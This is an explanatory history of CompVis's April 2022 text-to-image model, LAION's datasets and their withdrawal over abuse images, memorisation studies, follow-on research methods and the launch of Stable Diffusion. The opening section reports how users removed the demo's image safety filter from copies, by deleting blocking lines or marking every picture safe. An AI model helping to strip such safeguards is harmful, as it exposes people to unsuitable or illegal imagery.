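The Space had one safeguard of its own, a detector that LAION had published for sexual and other unsuitable images. The Space's code converted each finished picture into a CLIP vector and passed it to the detector. If any picture scored above 0.5, the visitor received an error message and none of the pictures. The message suggested trying another prompt and said that a harmless prompt might have triggered the filter because of a bias in the model.

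The filter checked only the pictures, so visitors could enter any prompt. It was part of the web page, not the model, so people who ran the checkpoint themselves never encountered it. It was also easy to remove from a copy of the demo. In *Update app.py*, 5dimension proposed deleting the lines that blocked flagged pictures. In another copy on Hugging Face, a user had added one line that marked every picture as safe, and said in the description that the filter was off.

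### Illegal images and the withdrawal of the datasets

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse material through links in LAION-5B, the much larger successor to LAION-400M. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. LAION took down its datasets, including LAION-400M, and called this a temporary precaution.

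Thiel counted images in LAION-5B, so his figures cannot be applied to the April model's training data. But LAION had drawn both datasets from the same web archive and used CLIP to look for illegal images in both. In an interview that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Thiel credited LAION with trying but said that it did not appear to have consulted child safety experts. LAION knew that the filter might miss some illegal images. 404 Media found an earlier message in which LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, admitted "there's no guarantee all of them are out". LAION complained that Stanford had told journalists before telling LAION, which delayed the takedown.

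In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada had supplied digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with fingerprints it had computed for its own data in 2023, so it could find matches without opening the images. It removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead already. LAION called this number an upper bound, but the bound applies only to material those organisations already knew about. LAION concluded that automatic filters alone were not reliable enough, and advised anyone collecting web data to use such lists of fingerprints.

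LAION also removed links to photographs of children that Human Rights Watch (2024) had reported as a breach of privacy. Human Rights Watch had checked less than 0.0001% of the dataset and expected many more such photographs to remain. It also pointed out that cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel agreed and told ABC News that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" (*Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*).

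### Can the model reproduce its training images?

In 2021, Birhane and colleagues raised the concern that a model might memorise illegal images and that sharing its weights might then spread those images. In April 2022, Rombach and colleagues warned that generative models can reveal their training data, but added that nobody yet fully understood how far this applied to image diffusion models.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured how often Stable Diffusion copied its training images. They took the captions of 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each. Among the 175 million results, they found near-exact copies of 94 training images. This rate is very low, even though they had searched where copying was most likely. But the test could only find close copies of the images they had chosen,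 so it does not show how many images the model had memorised in total.

The April model had less opportunity to memorise images because it trained on most pairs no more than once. That does little to prevent the model from memorising a picture that appears on hundreds of websites, since each copy can enter the dataset as a separate pair.

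## From the April model to Stable Diffusion in August 2022

Anyone who downloaded the April text-to-image model could run and modify it. Over the next four months, researchers and hobbyists taught it new words, used it to edit photographs and retrained it to draw logos. Meanwhile, CompVis released a model that looks up reference images in a database. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, two of the inventors of latent diffusion, led the work on Stable Diffusion.

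### Teaching the model a new word

It is hard to describe a particular object, such as one specific teapot, in a prompt. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *An Image is Worth One Word* with Textual Inversion, which they built on the April model. The user supplies three to five pictures of an object, and the method finds a new "word" for it.

The text transformer begins by looking up an embedding for each token of the prompt, a list of 1,280 numbers fixed during training. Gal and colleagues added a placeholder token, $S_*$, with an embedding $v$ that could still change. It starts as a copy of the embedding of an ordinary word such as "cat". At each step, the program takes one of the user's pictures, adds noise to its latent and pairs it with a neutral prompt such as "A photo of $S_*$". The U-Net predicts the noise, and the program adjusts $v$ to reduce the error:

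$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y_v)) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $y_v$ is the prompt containing the new word. CompVis trained the model with the same loss, but now the weights $\theta$ stay frozen and only the 1,280 numbers in $v$ change. After 5,000 steps, or about two hours on two V100s, the user can put $S_*$ into any prompt, for example to ask for an oil painting of the teapot.

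To test likeness, Gal and colleagues generated 64 pictures of each object and used CLIP to compare them with the user's own pictures. The generated pictures scored about as well as the user's pictures did against one another. Using two or three new words for one object did not clearly improve the likeness and made it harder to place the object in new scenes. Descriptions written by people did worse on both likeness and placement in new scenes. A user study with 1,200 responses showed a similar pattern. However, CLIP is not very sensitive to exact shape, which Gal and colleagues acknowledged their method often failed to reproduce.

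The method traces the prediction error back through the whole network, so it needs the model's weights. Gal and colleagues described the April model as the largest publicly available text-to-image model. They also warned that someone could use the method without permission to learn an artist's style from a few pictures.

### Editing part of a photograph

The April model made whole pictures and had no way to change part of an existing one. Avrahami, Fried and Lischinski (2022), in *Blended Latent Diffusion*, added this ability without any further training. The user marks a region of a photograph and types what should appear there. The program encodes the photograph as a latent and shrinks the mask $m$ to the same grid. At each sampling step the U-Net denoises the whole latent according to the prompt, which gives $z_{\text{fg}}$. The program also adds the matching amount of noise to the original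 latent, which gives $z_{\text{bg}}$, and blends the two:

$$z_t = m \odot z_{\text{fg}} + (1 - m) \odot z_{\text{bg}}$$

The mask is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position, so the new content appears only inside the region. The next denoising step smooths the boundary.

Working on latents caused two problems. The autoencoder loses fine detail, so faces and lettering outside the mask came out slightly altered. Avrahami and colleagues corrected this, when necessary, by fine-tuning the decoder on the photograph being edited. Thin masks almost disappear when each side shrinks by a factor of eight, so the program starts with a wider mask and narrows it as sampling proceeds.

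In a test with 50 random images and masks, a classifier recognised the requested object in 28.7% of the method's results. The rate was 10.4% for Blended Diffusion, the same researchers' earlier pixel-based method, and 1.9% for GLIDE (filtered), the reduced model OpenAI had released. The method produced a batch of 24 pictures in 53 seconds on an Nvidia A10 graphics processor, or 72 seconds with the decoder correction, while Blended Diffusion took 552 seconds. These figures come from the paper's 2023 version.

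The gap between the April model and GLIDE (filtered) shows how much the two release policies mattered to outside researchers. It is unclear how much of the gap came from OpenAI's filtering, because the April model also had nearly five times as many parameters.

When prompted to add a "big mountain" to an image, the April model sometimes produced a film poster with that title. The code that Avrahami, Fried and Lischinski published now also supports newer models, but its original version still requires the 5.7 GB April checkpoint.

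### Fine-tuned versions and a separate model

Other developers retrained the April model itself. jack000's *glid-3-xl* split the checkpoint into three files, for the text encoder, the autoencoder and the U-Net, and ran the model on OpenAI's older diffusion code. Developers could then fine-tune the U-Net alone for new kinds of pictures or for tasks such as inpainting. The *glid-3-xl* page on Replicate, a model-hosting service, shows 45,500 runs.

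In *ldm-finetune* (2022), LAION extended this code with three specialised models: erlich for logos, ongo for art and puck for pixel art. LAION created the repository on 1 June and last changed it on 5 August, before the public release of Stable Diffusion.

CLOOB-conditioned latent diffusion, by John David Pressman and Katherine Crowson, was a separate model from the April one. EleutherAI, an open research group, describes it as an efficient text-to-image model that can be trained without captions. Like CLIP, CLOOB converts images and text into vectors that can be compared directly, so a diffusion model can be trained with image vectors and later given the vector of a prompt instead.

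### Changing the style by changing the database

CompVis used the same property of CLIP in its retrieval-augmented diffusion models. In *Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models*, Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues (2022) questioned the practice of training ever larger networks on ever more data, and proposed pairing a smaller network with a database of images. The paper first appeared in April 2022, and CompVis released weights in July.

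During training, a search program finds the database images whose CLIP vectors are closest to that of the training image. The U-Net receives these neighbours' vectors through cross-attention, but no captions, while it learns to denoise the training image. To generate a picture, the user types a prompt, CLIP converts it into a vector, and the program retrieves the database images closest to that vector.

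The network has learned to make pictures that resemble whatever neighbours it receives. If the user replaces a database of photographs with one of Impressionist paintings, the neighbours are Impressionist paintings and the result looks like one too, without any change to the weights.

Rombach, Blattmann and Ommer (2022), in *Text-Guided Synthesis of Artistic Images with Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models*, scaled this up to a network of 1.3 billion parameters. They trained it on 100 million LAION images, used another 1.9 billion as the retrieval database, and raised the resolution in stages from 256×256 to 768×768. They removed watermarked and unsafe images from the training set, whereas the April model was trained on unfiltered data. CompVis released a general database of photographs (about 11 GB) and a set of ten art styles from the ArtBench collection (82 MB) for download.

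The usual way to get a style is to add "in the style of" to the prompt. Rombach and colleagues compared this with retrieval by generating 70 pictures per style with each method and using a classifier to identify the style. Retrieval almost always did better, but the test probably favoured it because the classifier was trained on CLIP features of ArtBench pictures and the retrieval model used CLIP vectors of pictures from the same collection. The classifier also did not measure whether a picture still matched its prompt. Rombach and colleagues warned in the repository's instructions that the small art databases did not work well for detailed control through text.

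### How ratings of generated pictures shaped the training data

Stable Diffusion's developers wanted to train mainly on attractive images. There were billions of images, too many to sort by hand, so they used a program that predicts how much people will like a picture. Some of the ratings used to train that program were for pictures made by the April model.

Pressman collected these ratings with a bot on the chat service Discord. Volunteers typed prompts, and the bot generated pictures for them to rate from 1 to 10. Pressman, under the user name JD-P, wrote the setup instructions in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*. They include downloading the April checkpoint, which Pressman calls "CompVis latent GLIDE". Pressman published the results in July 2022 as Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a dataset of more than 238,000 generated images.

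LAION then trained the predictor. According to Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, the first version learned from only 5,000 Simulacra ratings. The second used 176,000 of them, along with 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 photographs from an online photography contest. The predictor converts an image into a CLIP vector $c$ and computes a weighted sum of its numbers:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot c + b$$

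Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score is close to the ratings people gave. LAION scored the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B that had English captions, and about 600 million received 5 or more. Rombach and Esser's team removed small images and those likely to have watermarks from this group, then used the rest for the later stages of Stable Diffusion's training.

The April model's share of the ratings is unclear. Schuhmann lists both "CompVis latent GLIDE" and Stable Diffusion as sources of the Simulacra pictures. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) mentions only an early version of Stable Diffusion. In that paper, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues calculate that Simulacra pictures made up 34% of the images used to train the second predictor, so the April model's share must be smaller.

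Taylor and colleagues count 294 Simulacra raters, of whom the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. Pressman warned that most participants were probably Western and that they tended to prefer fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. Schuhmann chose the final predictor because its rankings looked best to him, although some alternatives predicted the ratings slightly more accurately.

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on about 249,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York to see what it scores highly. The median score was 5.73 for European paintings and 4.71 for the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. A cut-off of 5 would keep most of the European paintings and remove most of the other group. In a separate collection, abstract paintings had a median of 4.94.

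Photographs of three-dimensional objects tend to score low, which explains part of the museum gap. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median of only 4.72. Besides the Simulacra raters, contest photographs also influenced the predictor, making up about 60% of its training images.

### What Stable Diffusion changed

| | April text-to-image model | Stable Diffusion v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Transformer trained with the U-Net | Frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 |
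| Parameters | 1.45 billion in total | 860 million in the U-Net, 123 million in the text encoder |
| Training resolution | 256×256 | 256×256, then 512×512 |
| Training data | LAION-400M | Subsets of LAION-5B |
| Autoencoder | f = 8, four channels | f = 8, four channels |
| Graphics memory | Not stated; the checkpoint is 5.7 GB | At least 10 GB |
| Licence | MIT for the repository | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M |
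| Safeguards | Output filter in the web demo only | Licence restrictions, plus an image checker and invisible watermark in the sampling script |

The new text encoder followed an idea from Imagen, a text-to-image model that Google described in May 2022. Imagen kept a pretrained text encoder frozen while the diffusion model was trained. Rombach and Esser (2022) credited Imagen for this choice in the *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card*. Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned images, whereas Imagen's main model used T5, trained on text alone.

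The change also made the model smaller. Nearly all of the reduction came from the text encoder, which was a transformer with roughly 0.6 billion parameters in the April model. The U-Nets of the two models were about the same size.

More compute allowed a higher resolution and much longer training. Rombach and Esser reported a total of 150,000 GPU-hours on 256 A100s, which would take about 24 days running continuously. The total is about 33 times the rough estimate of 190 A100-days for the April model.

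The training schedule in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion* repository helps explain the difference. The fourth checkpoint, v1-4, trained for about 1.17 million steps of 2,048 image-caption pairs each. That is about 2.4 billion pairs, nine times as many as for the April model. About 80% of the steps used 512×512 images, whose latents have four times as many values as those of 256×256 images. In the last stage, the team left out the caption 10% of the time to improve classifier-free guidance.

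It's hard to say how much each change improved the pictures, because the team changed the encoder, data, resolution and training time together. CompVis compared the new checkpoints with one another at 512×512, using 10,000 prompts, and did not optimise them for FID. The April model's score came from a different test, so it is not comparable with the new checkpoints' scores.

Rombach and Esser warned that the model still could not write legible text, sometimes got faces wrong and did poorly on prompts such as "A red cube on top of a blue sphere".

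Stable Diffusion's licence, OpenRAIL-M, was stricter than the April one. It allows commercial use but bans a list of harmful uses. CompVis also advised against building products on the weights without further safety measures. The image checker and the watermark were only part of the script, so users could remove them, as they could the April demo's filter.

### The launch and the question of credit

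Stability AI, a London company led by Emad Mostaque, provided the computing time. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company said it had trained the model over the previous month on its cluster of 4,000 A100s. The 256 processors in the model card were therefore a small part of the cluster. By then, more than 10,000 people were testing the model and making 1.7 million images a day.

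On 10 August 2022, researchers whose requests were approved got access to the Stable Diffusion weights on Hugging Face. The early terms limited the weights to research and barred recipients from sharing them without the developers' consent. The weights became public on 22 August under the OpenRAIL-M licence.

At the time, Stability AI named Esser of Runway and Rombach of LMU Munich as the leaders of the work. The model card, which the two men wrote, lists only them as developers.

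CompVis and Stability AI differ more on what Stability AI contributed. CompVis called the model a collaboration with Stability AI and Runway that built on its own earlier work, and thanked Stability AI for a "generous compute donation". Stability AI also claimed a part in the research, listing support from its own generative AI team and saying the model drew on insights from Crowson, whom it described as its lead generative AI developer. Stable Diffusion's example command uses Crowson's version of the PLMS sampler, which is some evidence for this claim, but Crowson had already contributed that sampler to the latent-diffusion repository in April. The core design came from the December 2021 paper, which had no author from Stability AI.

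### The repositories since then

In a June 2026 snapshot, the latent-diffusion repository had about 12,850 stars on GitHub, and Stable Diffusion's had more than 70,000. CompVis last changed the latent-diffusion code in February 2024. Users still report problems and propose fixes, but at the time of the snapshot 291 issues were open and CompVis had accepted no proposed changes in the previous year.

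The instructions still give download addresses on the group's own server for the April checkpoint and the retrieval-augmented model, and still link to the defunct Hugging Face demo. Stable Diffusion's sampling script still has a "laion400m" option, which runs the April model instead.
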